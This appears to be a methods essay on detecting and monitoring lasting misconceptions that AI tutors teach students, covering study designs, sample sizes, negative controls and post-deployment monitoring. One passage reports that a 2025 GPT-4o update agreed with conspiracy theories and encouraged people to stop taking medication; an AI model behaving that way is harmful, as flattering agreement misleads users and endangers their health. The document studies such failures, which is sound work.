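- *Test different students at different times.* Randomly choose some students to test in October and correct immediately, and test others for the first time in March.

With the last design, nobody has to leave a student uncorrected for months after discovering that they are wrong. But it shows only how a belief changes across the group, not which students kept it. To follow individuals, researchers have to test the same people twice. They can still check whether the early test affected the later one by comparing these students with others who took only the later test.

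### Finding errors that nobody listed

These tests work only if someone already suspects that learners hold a particular false belief. A tutor could teach thousands of students an error that nobody has thought to test for, so researchers also need ways to find new errors.

One way is to look for wrong answers that the same students tend to choose. Segado and colleagues analyzed 10,039 students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory without telling the program which options matched which misconceptions. Their method groups options by estimating several traits for each student and how strongly each trait predicts choosing each option. It found 14 traits. The main one closely tracked the total score, while the others each involved a few wrong options. One of these corresponded to the known belief that the latest force sets an object's direction.

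That group also included an unexpected answer, in which a rocket returns to its original direction once its engine is off. Students with this belief usually expect the new motion to continue for a while after the force stops, so researchers who had only counted the expected wrong answers would have missed this one. A person still has to interpret each group, since the cause could be something other than a false belief, such as trouble reading a graph. The method also needs large samples to find weaker patterns, and it can't find a belief that none of the options express.

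Open questions don't have that last limitation. Suppose students are asked to write the median of 3, 9, 8, 4 and 1. The correct answer is 4, but students who forget to order the numbers will write 8. If 15% of the class writes 8, somebody should find out why, even if nobody predicted that answer. The AFT article's cutoff, which required at least half of the wrong answers to be the same, is useful for common errors but could easily miss one that a tutor taught to 5% of the class.

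Language models can help explain popular wrong answers. Parker and Zavala-Cerna used data from 3,802 enrollments in five online biomedical courses. They chose central topics on which students consistently did badly, then gave a language model the quiz questions, the students' answers and the lecture transcripts, and asked it to describe the misconceptions. Experts rated the descriptions as excellent, which shows they were plausible, but interviews with the students would be better evidence that they were right. Starting from the hardest topics would also miss a tutor's error on a topic that most students find easy.

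The same approach could use tutoring logs in place of lecture transcripts, though Parker and Zavala-Cerna didn't test this. A model would extract the tutor's general claims, such as definitions and rules, and a different model would compare them with a textbook. A person would check the apparent errors, starting with those that reached the most students, and write a question for each one that students seemed likely to keep believing.

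Mitton and colleagues' system could help with the students' side of the conversation. Most of the misconceptions in their data appeared only once, which suggests that any fixed list will be incomplete. Their system always chooses a label from its list, so it would mislabel a new error as a known one. But it first generates a free-form description of the misconception. Researchers could keep those descriptions and read the ones that don't closely match any label, especially if similar descriptions appear for several students.

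## How to trace a belief back to the tutor

In the invented statistics course, 40% of the students who heard the tutor's false definition of a p-value believed it six months later, compared with 30% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from *confounding*. Students who were already confused about p-values are more likely to ask the tutor about them and more likely to hold the false belief later, so hearing the error would be correlated with believing it even if the error had no effect.

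A test at the start of the course can remove some of the confounding. Suppose it shows that 36% of the students who went on to hear the error already held the belief, compared with 30% of the others. A method called difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

With these figures, the effect is (40 − 36) − (30 − 30), or 4 percentage points. The error misled about 40 of the 1,000 exposed students, not 100.

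The main assumption behind this calculation, as Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, is *parallel trends*, which means that without the error both groups would have changed by the same amount. Here, the exposed students would have stayed at 36%, just as the others stayed at 30%. But students who ask about p-values are trying to clear up their confusion, and a correct answer might have brought their figure down to 25%. The effect of the error is then four points compared with no answer, and 15 points compared with a correct answer.

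The second comparison is more useful for judging a tutor. The conversation logs may make it possible, because an AI tutor can answer the same question correctly for one student and wrongly for the next. But which students get the wrong answer isn't entirely random. A student who asks "so p is the chance that the null hypothesis is true, right?" probably believes it already, and is also more likely to get a tutor to agree. Researchers should therefore compare students who asked in similar words and gave the same answer on the first test.

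The first test also has to come before the error. If a student hears the wrong definition in week one and takes the test in week two, the belief will look as if it was there all along.

Even a good estimate for the group doesn't show whether the tutor misled a particular student. If the effect is four percentage points, the tutor misled 40 of the 400 exposed students who hold the belief, so the chance that it misled any one of them is about one in ten. (This assumes that no one who would otherwise hold the belief rejected it because of the wrong definition.) Unusual errors are much easier to trace. If only 1% of students would hold a strange belief anyway, and 11% of those who heard it from the tutor do, the tutor is responsible for about ten of every 11 cases among those who heard it.

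### Randomizing who gets the tutor

Randomly choosing which students get the tutor removes confounding from the comparison between the two groups as a whole, because confused students are equally likely to end up in either. But the trial measures the combined effect of everything the tutor does. Suppose the tutor gives 5% of its students the wrong definition, which makes them ten points more likely to hold the false belief, and gives another 10% a correct explanation, which makes them five points less likely to hold it. The two effects cancel, so the trial finds no difference. That result is correct about whether the tutor makes the misconception more common overall, but it doesn't show that the tutor misled some students.

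A better way to trace errors is to randomly assign every student one of two tutors. Each tutor will probably make some mistakes that the other doesn't. Suppose Tutor A gives the wrong definition of a p-value and Tutor B gives the right one. The researchers can compare the students in each group who asked about p-values. The two sets of students should have been about equally confused when they asked, since they hadn't yet heard either answer. Only each student's first question on the topic should count, because Tutor A's answer could affect whether the student asks again.

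This design needs two tutors with different errors. If both run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake, and the comparison will show nothing.

### Introducing the tutor in stages

School systems often introduce a tutor in some schools before others, so researchers can compare schools that have it with schools still waiting. Nobody has to go without it permanently. The comparison again depends on parallel trends, which could fail if the schools with the most enthusiastic teachers or the weakest results go first.

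The arithmetic can also go wrong. Suppose a tutor's error spreads the p-value misconception in two schools that would otherwise have stayed at 30%:

| | Summer | Fall | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A (gets the tutor in fall) | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| School B (gets the tutor in spring) | 30% | 30% | 35% |

Between fall and spring, the misconception rose by five points in School B and ten in School A. A researcher who used School A as the comparison would conclude that the tutor *reduced* the misconception in School B by five points. School A is a bad comparison because the tutor's effect there was still growing. Baker and colleagues warn that the simple regressions researchers used for years can give estimates with the wrong sign in staggered designs. They recommend building the estimate from separate two-group comparisons. Each should use schools that don't yet have the tutor as the comparison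 group, so the spring comparison here needs a third school that hasn't started using it.

Results from earlier years can show whether the schools were already drifting apart. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which studied the staggered adoption of an AI coding tool, describes such checks and also matches adopters with similar projects that hadn't adopted the tool. If the schools were drifting apart, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting the drift forward. Suppose the gap between two groups of schools was 0, 2 and 4 points in the three years before the tutor arrived, and 10 points afterward. The usual method assumes the gap would have stayed at 4, which gives an effect of 6. Continuing the trend gives an expected gap of 6 and an effect of 4. Projecting the trend requires several years of answers to the same question about p-values,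 which few schools will have.

### Comparing versions of a model

An update to the tutor can remove an error or introduce one. If the October version gives the wrong definition and the January version gives the right one, researchers can compare students who asked before the update with those who asked after it. If the old version is still available, they can also put the students' original questions to both versions to see where the answers differ.

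Other things also change between October and January, which weakens this comparison. Students who ask about p-values in January may be catching up, while those who asked in October were keeping pace with the course. The update may also have made the tutor clearer in general. The company can remove the first problem by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users first, so that both versions are in use at the same time. The new version may still be clearer in general, but that improvement should also show up on topics where both versions were right.

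Correcting the tutor doesn't undo what students have already learned from it, so a student who heard the false definition in October still counts as exposed in March, even if the tutor has been corrected by then. Baker and colleagues' guide concentrates on treatments that stay in place once they start, and their *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025) discusses treatments that turn on and off.

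### Misconceptions the tutor never touched

Researchers can also check for confounding by measuring a false belief that the tutor never discussed, such as the belief that a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails. Suppose 29% of the students who heard the p-value error believe this, compared with 25% of the others. The tutor can't have caused that four-point gap, so the exposed students were probably more confused about statistics in general.

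Epidemiologists call this a *negative control*. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the exposure must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest. A belief about confidence intervals could fail the first condition, since a student might infer it from the false definition of a p-value. A belief about the capital of Australia meets the first but probably fails the second, because confusion about statistics has little to do with it. The coin belief looks suitable, as long as researchers can confirm from the logs that the tutor didn't correct it either.

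Subtracting the four points from the ten gives the tutor's effect only if earlier confusion raised both beliefs by the same amount. In this example it didn't. The first test showed a six-point head start on the p-value belief, so the resulting estimate of six points would be two points too high.

Using many untouched misconceptions makes the check more reliable. Bots and colleagues describe a method from drug research that uses dozens of negative controls (37 and 67 in the two original examples) to estimate the size of the gap that bias alone tends to produce. If 40 untouched misconceptions showed an average gap of four points with a standard deviation of two, a ten-point gap would stand out clearly, but a six-point gap would not.

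Negative controls can also reveal uneven testing. If teachers quiz the tutor's users more closely than other students, they will find more of every misconception among the users, including ones the tutor never mentioned. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains how to choose a control for this purpose. But *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that a difference between the groups on the control doesn't prove the main result is biased, and that the absence of a difference may mean two biases canceled out.

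### The New York and Los Angeles restrictions

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium from preschool through eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all its roughly 378,000 students, also for a year (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Both cities could serve as comparison groups for districts that still use AI tutors, but the comparisons would have serious flaws.

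Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, notes that students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own devices and accounts. A comparison with other districts would therefore measure the effect of AI use at school and could miss chatbot errors that students encounter at home. New York's teachers may also keep using AI to plan lessons, so a chatbot's false definition could reach a class on a worksheet.

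Both districts also restricted screen time at about the same time. New York introduced its limits along with the moratorium. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* recommends at most 30 minutes of individual screen time a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Los Angeles had introduced its restrictions earlier in the summer. If a misconception becomes less common in either city, the cause could be less time on tablets.

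The districts' policies also weren't random, since parents and teachers in both cities had campaigned for restrictions. Those parents may differ from parents elsewhere in how they help with homework. New York had paused software purchases over the summer, so some schools may have changed their plans before the moratorium began. Los Angeles is better in this respect, because its announcement surprised even district officials. But K-12 Dive reports that only students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools there before the change, so it took little official access away from younger students.

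New York's high schools offer a better opportunity. Up to 50,000 students can take part in pilots of five AI tools, in at most five classes per school. Each student may join only one pilot, which makes it easier to trace a belief to a particular tool. Samuels says any high school can apply and the district will review applications case by case. If more schools apply than the district can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give the rest the same delayed tests.

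The district is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Its advisory coalition will report in April 2027, too soon to find out whether students still hold a false belief six months after a spring lesson. The restrictions may also end before a long follow-up is finished. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023, but by August 2023 leaders of both districts were talking about allowing more use.

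### How many learners a study needs

A study needs enough learners to distinguish the tutor's effect from chance. Researchers commonly aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two equal groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ hold the belief, the number of learners needed in each group is approximately:

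n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a comparison of 30% with 40%, n is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353. The table applies the formula to other comparisons in the invented course.

| Comparison | Shares holding the belief | Learners needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
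| Exposed and unexposed, perfect test | 40% and 30% | 353 |
| Exposed and unexposed, imperfect test | 38% and 31% | 719 |
| Exposed and equally confused students, perfect test | 40% and 36% | 2,300 |
| Whole cohorts with and without the error | 30.5% and 30% | 132,000 |

The last row shows why records of exposure matter more than the size of the cohort. Averaging over the whole cohort makes the gap 20 times smaller. The number of learners needed grows roughly with the square of that factor, so the study needs about 375 times as many. With good logs, a university could detect the ten-point gap with a few hundred exposed students, but if it knew only who was enrolled, even the whole course of 20,000 would be too few.

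The records also need to be accurate. If half of the students logged as exposed never read the tutor's message, the gap falls from ten points to five, and the study needs about 1,370 students in each group.

If the tutor's real effect is only four points, as in the third row, detecting it would take two equal groups of 2,300, but the course has only 1,000 exposed students. Comparing all of them with a larger group of 19,000 equally confused students would help a bit, giving a power of about 71%, but a course is unlikely to have that many. Researchers would probably have to combine several courses that used the same tutor.

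### Between the lesson and the test

**Dropout.** Students who hold a false belief may be more likely to fail or leave. Suppose 400 of 1,000 exposed students hold the belief, and 30% of them drop out, compared with 10% of the other 600. That leaves 280 students with the belief and 540 without it, so the measured share falls from 40% to 34%. If unexposed students drop out at the same rates, their share falls from 30% to 25%, and the gap between the groups narrows only from ten points to about nine. If only exposed students drop out, the gap narrows to about four points.

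Researchers can work out how far the missing students could skew the result by considering the two extremes. If none of the 180 missing students held the belief, the true share would be 28%. If all of them did, it would be 46%. That range is too wide to be much use, so reaching a random sample of those who left is worth considerable effort.

If a lecture in February corrects the false definition for everyone, the gap between the groups in March shows how much harm survived ordinary teaching. A university would want to know this, but the gap doesn't show how long the belief would have lasted without later teaching. Recording when each class covered the topic helps to separate the two. Excluding students who got extra help would be a mistake, because the tutor's error may be why they needed it.

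**Classmates.** All the calculations so far assume that one student's exposure doesn't affect another student's beliefs. This may be false, because students share notes. When an error spreads to unexposed students, the gap between the two groups shrinks, so the estimate of how many students the tutor misled falls while the true number rises. Suppose the 1,000 exposed students pass the error on, and the share of the other 19,000 who believe it rises from 30% to 32%. The measured gap is now eight points, which suggests that the tutor misled 80 students. The true number is 480, with 100 misled directly and 380 through their classmates.

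Randomizing whole classes or schools reduces this problem but requires more students, because classmates tend to resemble each other. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates are, from 0 to 1. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the required sample rises from 353 students per group to about 777.

A student in the comparison group may ask ChatGPT about p-values at home and get the same wrong explanation. This narrows the gap between the groups even though the tutor is just as wrong. Researchers can ask students which other tools they used and invite them to share the conversations, but some will forget and others won't want to admit it. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by studying an error that only one tutor makes.

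### Why each learner needs a random test date

To find out how long a false belief lasts, researchers have to test learners after different delays. If they test whoever is available, the learners tested late will differ from those tested early. In the Colorado physics study, for example, the few students who returned after more than a year may have had little in common with those who returned after about a month. Testing everyone on the same day in May doesn't solve this, because students who heard the error in October would have a longer delay than those who heard it in March, but would also have been at a different stage of the course when they heard it.

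Randomly assigning test dates makes the groups comparable. At the start, each learner is assigned a single test date, such as one week, one month, three months or six months after a lesson. Testing each learner only once also avoids repeated tests, which can change the belief. Chae, Groeling and Song provide a precedent in their second fact-checking experiment, which used the time lag itself as an experimental treatment, according to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*. Unexposed learners also need random test dates because the background prevalence of the belief can change over the year.

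In the invented course, using four dates would leave 250 exposed and 4,750 unexposed students for each date. That gives about an 88% chance of detecting a ten-point gap on any one date, but it is far too few students to measure fading. If the gap fell from ten points to five between two dates, the study would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant change.

### Planting errors on purpose

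In the cleanest experiment, the tutor would tell randomly chosen learners something false, and no one would correct them for months. This experiment is also the hardest to justify, especially with children.

Researchers have already made chatbots give learners wrong answers on purpose. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots in workshops. A separate model graded the settings each child had written. If it gave a low grade for clarity, specificity or coherence, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. The children couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on.

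The researchers had approval from a university ethics board, written consent from parents and the children's own agreement. They also had a good reason for the false replies, since the workshops taught children to spot a chatbot's mistakes, which is hard to practice without mistakes to find. But the setting applied to whole courses, and all students did the same activities whether or not they had consented to the research. Math was the most common subject for the tutoring chatbots the older children built, so some false replies may have been about school math. The system kept every test conversation, so it would be possible to show each child exactly which replies were false.

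A study of delayed harm couldn't rely on the same justification, because its learners would have to take the false statement for ordinary teaching, and the researchers would need some of them to keep believing it. Letting a child believe false chemistry until June would require a very different kind of consent from a workshop about chatbot errors.

Alternatively, researchers could have a tutor teach an invented subject, such as the grammar of a made-up language or the rules of an imaginary economy, and give some learners a wrong rule. They could then test those learners months later without having damaged their knowledge of anything real. However, learners would find nothing outside the experiment that supports or contradicts the rule, whereas a student with a false belief about p-values encounters textbooks that contradict it and other students who share it. Researchers also couldn't use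 invented subjects to study how tutors reinforce misconceptions, because learners would have no prior beliefs about them.

Researchers can also plant a real error, measure whether learners believe it, and correct it before they leave, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. This can't show how long an uncorrected error lasts, but a delayed test can show how much of a corrected one returns. Since corrections often fade, the researchers should also explain the right answer properly and check on participants later.

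The remaining alternative is to study errors that tutors make anyway. This avoids deception, but a researcher who finds the false definition in the logs in October can't decently wait until March to see who still believes it. A more defensible study puts questions about common misconceptions into tests scheduled in advance, and corrects any tutor error as soon as someone finds it. If no one finds the error until March, the earlier answers will already show how long students believed it. If teachers can't reach all the affected students at once, they can choose the order by lottery and test each student just before the correction, which provides evidence without prolonging the wait.

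## How to monitor whole cohorts after deployment

A study like this follows one error in one course. In ordinary use, a tutor changes with every update and gets new students every fall, and nobody knows in advance which of its errors will matter. Monitoring therefore means routinely testing each cohort for many false beliefs and checking whether any are more common among learners who heard them from the tutor.

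Separate trials can't substitute for monitoring whole cohorts, because each trial tests one version of a tutor, and the company may have replaced that version by the time the results come out. Trials are becoming more common, though. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers that test cause and effect, up from 20 in March.

### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

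The closest thing to a monitoring system is a set of tools that OpenAI announced in March 2026. It developed the tools with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, and intends to release them publicly. The suite has five parts:

| Part | What it does | Could it reveal a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | No, they change the tutor and don't measure the learner |
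| Learning interaction classifiers | Find moments of learning in chats and label features such as engagement and error correction | Only if they also check that the "correction" was right |
| Learning quality graders | Score each moment on whether the learner achieved their objective and how good the teaching was | Only if they check the facts |
| Longitudinal learning graders | Track how the same learner's persistence, planning and engagement change over time | Not by themselves |
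| Standardized tests | Measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | No, unless someone adds questions about the subject |

The suite also tracks *recall*, which OpenAI defines as how accurately a learner remembers content from earlier interactions. By that definition, a student would score high for accurately remembering the tutor's false claim that a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis. The quality graders could have a similar problem, because a student who asks for a definition, gets a false one and leaves satisfied may seem to have achieved their objective.

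Schools can add exam scores, but a total score doesn't show which false beliefs a student holds. OpenAI doesn't describe any part of the suite as checking whether learners' beliefs are true.

Adding such a check wouldn't be hard. The suite already reads the conversations, follows the same learner for months and delivers tests through ChatGPT. Someone would have to compare the tutor's claims with a reliable source and add a few test questions about the false ones.

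Other companies' models can be analyzed in the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used automatic labels to study 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that the user was trying to learn something in 70% of them. For each of those 175,000 conversations, one label records the concept the user wanted to learn and another records how Claude taught it. Neither label records whether the explanation was correct, but a reviewer could use the concept label to find explanations of p-values, for example, and check them.

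### Twenty thousand students in Estonia

OpenAI is testing its suite in Estonia, in a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. A national program called AI Leap gives these students a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions instead of giving them answers. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the study as a randomized trial that combines chat logs with standardized tests. The researchers also track motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation.

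There seem to be no results yet. Apolitical reports that the effects on learning are unknown and that findings are due later in 2026. In June, Grant reported in *Estonia Is Fighting Brain Rot* that the researchers had measured students' cognitive skills and attitudes to learning before and after the rollout, and hoped to announce early results this year.

When the results arrive, it will matter how many students used the app. By March 2026, 7,700 had activated their accounts and just under half of those used it each week, so fewer than one in five of the program's students were regular users. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and an error from one of those tools wouldn't appear in the app's logs. Apolitical doesn't say who the comparison group is, which matters because every upper secondary school in the country got the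 app at the same time.

Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the app. Apolitical's examples include whether the app prompts students to catch their own mistakes and asks them to explain their reasoning. These are good practices, but a tutor could follow them all and still teach the wrong definition of a p-value.

False beliefs don't appear in the program's list of risks either. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the program in the first half of 2026 for the foundation that runs it. AI Leap's summary of the assessment lists 12 risks, including cheating, data breaches, rising costs and a drift away from Estonian values. The closest to false beliefs is the risk that the app may not be grounded well enough in the Estonian curriculum, but that concern is about the country's language and culture.

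In September, the program expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger students. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that students in basic schools don't get the app yet. The program's director, Ivo Visak, told the newspaper that these students use AI on a massive scale anyway. Monitoring based on the app's logs would miss everything they hear from other chatbots.

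### A developer that measures its own product

OpenAI supplies the Estonian tutor, helped design the measures and is a partner in the trial. It has similar arrangements elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) lists eight partners in the first cohort of its program for national education systems, including Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan, and adds Singapore as a ninth partner. It says deployments begin as research partnerships that use the suite. OpenAI's research network, the Learning Lab, is also meant to inform its products, according to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

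Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That worry is reasonable for future results, but it doesn't apply to the study mode trial that prompted it. OpenAI used exam scores in that trial and reported no clear gain in one of the two subjects. It has also promised to publish the Estonian findings, and two universities are involved.

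I'm more worried about what the measures leave out. A company could report honestly on persistence, motivation and memory for years without looking for false beliefs. OpenAI's other research has a similar gap. *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with Bocconi University in which more than 1,000 students worked on a real-world assignment. The researchers looked at the quality and originality of the students' work, which are worth knowing but don't show what the students came to believe.

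It would help if outside researchers chose the monitoring items and received the answers at the same time as the company. They would still depend on the company for the logs.

### What drug safety offers

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because a trial before approval may be too small or too short to reveal a rare or slow side effect. They therefore keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale, which is called pharmacovigilance. Balendran's *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* describes a proposal to monitor AI in healthcare in the same way, under the name algorithmovigilance, which Embi coined in 2021. The proposal takes five principles from drug safety: keep evaluating a system after approval, report incidents, describe them in standard terms, work out whether the system caused them, and tell the people affected.

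The proposal doesn't cover tutoring, but most of it applies there too. Standard terms would be especially useful. Suppose one university records that its tutor "called p the probability of the null", and another that its tutor "said 1 − p is the chance the drug works". These are the same mistake, but a search for either phrase would miss the other record. The list of 546 misconceptions that Mitton and colleagues used for math could be a starting point, though it would need constant additions.

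Drug safety reports also usually record exactly what the patient received. Reports to VAERS, the American system for vaccine side effects, include the vaccine's brand and batch. The equivalent for a tutor is to record the model version and the instructions it was running with, because an update can introduce an error overnight.

The comparison with drugs is limited because every dose in a batch should be the same, while a tutor can explain p-values correctly to one student and wrongly to the next. Researchers also need the conversation itself to know what a tutor told a student, whereas a hospital record may be enough to show that a patient received a drug.

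### When the person harmed doesn't know

Several proposals would let the public report problems with AI. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a system for collecting reports of failures from developers and users, partly because private companies hold most of the information about how their models behave after release. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose gathering individual reports about one AI system and acting when many describe the same thing. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use. Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote in *Safe beyond sale* that only voluntary programs collected reports of AI incidents.

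Public complaints can reveal problems with a deployed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained online that the new version was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem was serious and widespread enough for people to notice without a formal reporting system, and ask what subtler problems are going unreported.

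A seeded misconception is a good candidate for cohort monitoring. Dai and colleagues' system relies on people reporting when they believe something has gone wrong, but a student who accepts a false definition thinks the lesson went well. Even with a report button and a bonus, learners in the statistics experiment had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

Student reports can reveal an error even when few students notice it. If 1,000 students hear the same error and only 2% report it, that's 20 reports, and somebody should look into it. But the reporting rate will vary by error. Students will report an explanation that contradicts itself or gives an impossible answer. They are least likely to report an error that fits what they already believe, which is also the kind most likely to last. If no reports arrive, the tutor may be accurate, or students may be believing its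 errors.

Students will also report true statements that contradict what they believe, and a count of reports doesn't show how common an error is. If reports double between October and January, the tutor may have got worse, or more students may have found the report button.

Teachers may be better placed than their students to report errors. A teacher who sees six students make the same strange mistake can report it even if none of them suspects anything. But this works only if the mistake comes up while the students are still in that teacher's class.

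### Assembling a monitoring system

To find delayed harm, a monitoring system has to test learners who feel fine rather than wait for complaints. Most parts of such a system already exist separately, but nobody seems to have combined them for AI tutors. The table's middle column lists what people already do or have proposed, and the last column lists new suggestions.

| Step | What exists or what others propose | What would be new |
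|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the tutor's errors | OpenAI's suite and *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* label learning conversations automatically | Check the tutor's claims and record who received each false one |
| 2. Choose monitoring items | Physics departments reuse the same concept inventories for years | Write items for errors found in the logs |
| 3. Give each learner a few | ALEKS picks some placement questions at random | Choose extra exposed learners for each item |
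| 4. Retest at set intervals | OpenAI's suite tracks the same learners over time | Give each learner a random test date for a particular belief |
| 5. Compare exposed with unexposed learners | VAERS compares reports of a side effect with an expected baseline | Measure the baseline among unexposed learners |
| 6. Investigate alarms | Balendran describes assessing whether an AI system caused an incident | Check the logs, the question and what learners believed beforehand |

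For each false statement the tutor makes, the log should record the learner's code, the date, the model version, the tutor's exact words and whether anyone later corrected the statement. It should leave out the rest of the conversation, since a school can check what the tutor said about p-values without knowing what else the student talked about. Stein and Dunlop warn that even government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom. A different model from the tutor should look for the errors, since a model may overlook its own, as GPT-5.2 did in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark.

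The company usually has the conversations and the school has the test results. Somebody has to match them, which they can do with a code that stands in for the student's name.

Some test items should check for errors found in the logs, and others should check for common misconceptions, in case the reviewers missed something. A few should cover beliefs the tutor never addressed, as negative controls. The wording has to stay the same from year to year. If a question about p-values is reworded more clearly in 2027 and fewer students get it wrong, nobody can tell whether the tutor improved or the new wording helped.

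Questions that stay the same also leak, and once students share the answer, the misconception will seem to fade. Researchers can guard against this by writing a replacement early and using both versions with one cohort, so that they can compare the results before retiring the old one.

In the invented statistics course, 1,000 students heard the tutor's error and 19,000 did not. Suppose the university gives the p-value question to a random 400 of the exposed students and a random 4,000 of the rest. It needs to sample each group separately, because a random 4,400 from the whole course would include only about 220 exposed students.

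If each of the 20,000 students answers five questions, the university gets 100,000 answers, enough to test 22 beliefs this thoroughly. Testing 500 beliefs would take 2.2 million answers, or five from each of 440,000 students. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) says the Estonian program planned to reach an additional 38,000 students in 2026. That would bring its total to 58,000, enough to test only about 65 beliefs. Jordan might be able to test all 500, since OpenAI reports that over a million students there have used the country's AI education assistant.

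**Retests and comparisons.** Test dates should be random, and analysts should compare exposed and unexposed learners tested after the same delay. If the tutor gave everyone the same false definition, the best comparison is an earlier cohort that answered the same item. With 4,400 answers from each cohort, a university would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to about 33%, but a new textbook or a different lecturer could also cause a rise of that size.

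### When a gap should raise an alarm

Suppose the results for the p-value question come back like this:

| | Hold the false belief | Don't hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Unexposed | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |

That's 40% of exposed students and 30% of the rest. Drug-safety researchers often compare groups with an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other:

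odds ratio = (160 ÷ 240) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 2,800) = 1.56

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. To see how far chance could have moved the result, take its natural logarithm, which is 0.442. The standard error of the logarithm comes from the four counts:

standard error = √(1/160 + 1/240 + 1/1,200 + 1/2,800) = 0.108

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below 0.442 to 1.96 above it. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 1.26 to 1.92. The estimate of 0.442 is 4.1 standard errors from zero. If exposed and unexposed students were really equally likely to hold the belief, a difference this large in either direction would occur about four times in 100,000.

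The monitor may be testing many beliefs, and at the usual 5% level, testing 500 would produce about 25 false alarms even if the tutor had no effect on any of them. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 beliefs, a result must have a p-value below 0.0001 to raise an alarm. The p-value here is about 0.00004, which is low enough.

A common rule of thumb in drug safety would miss the effect in the example. The rule flags a drug when a side effect's share of reports for that drug is at least twice its share for other drugs, and there are enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. Exposed students in the example are only 1.33 times as likely as unexposed students to hold the belief, and even the odds ratio is well below 2.

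Doubling is a reasonable standard for a rare side effect, but many misconceptions are already common. For the p-value belief to double, 60% of exposed students would have to hold it. A belief that more than half of unexposed students hold could never double. But the rule would flag a belief held by 4% of exposed students and 1% of the others. In a group of 400, that's 12 extra students with a misconception, compared with 40 in the p-value example.

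Drug monitors have good reason to use ratios, because they often know how many reports they have but not how many people took the drug. A tutor's logs record how many students heard each error, so a monitor can use the difference between the groups to estimate how many students are affected.

The calculation also assumes that the question identifies the false belief perfectly. With the imperfect question described earlier, the measured shares would be 38% and 31%. The p-value would be about 0.004, which is too high to pass the correction for 500 beliefs, so the same amount of damage would go undetected.

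### Checking the results as they arrive

Checking results during the year avoids a long wait, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests one belief at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of answers, using all the answers collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. For 500 beliefs, that means roughly 97 false alarms, instead of 25 if each belief were tested only once.

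*Sequential testing* avoids this by setting stricter thresholds that allow for the repeated looks. One could divide the threshold again, so that 500 beliefs and ten looks require a p-value below 0.00001. The result in the p-value example would then not raise an alarm. A better-known method, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence at first and less as the data build up. With one belief, five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the first look requires a p-value below about 0.000005, and the last requires one below about 0.04. An early look can therefore catch a disaster without using up much of the allowance for false alarms. The result in the p-value example would still raise an alarm at the final look, even with the correction for 500 beliefs.

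Updates to the tutor complicate this. If the company corrects the tutor in January, the analyst should analyze students who used the old version separately from those who used the new one, regardless of when they take the test.

### The cost of false alarms

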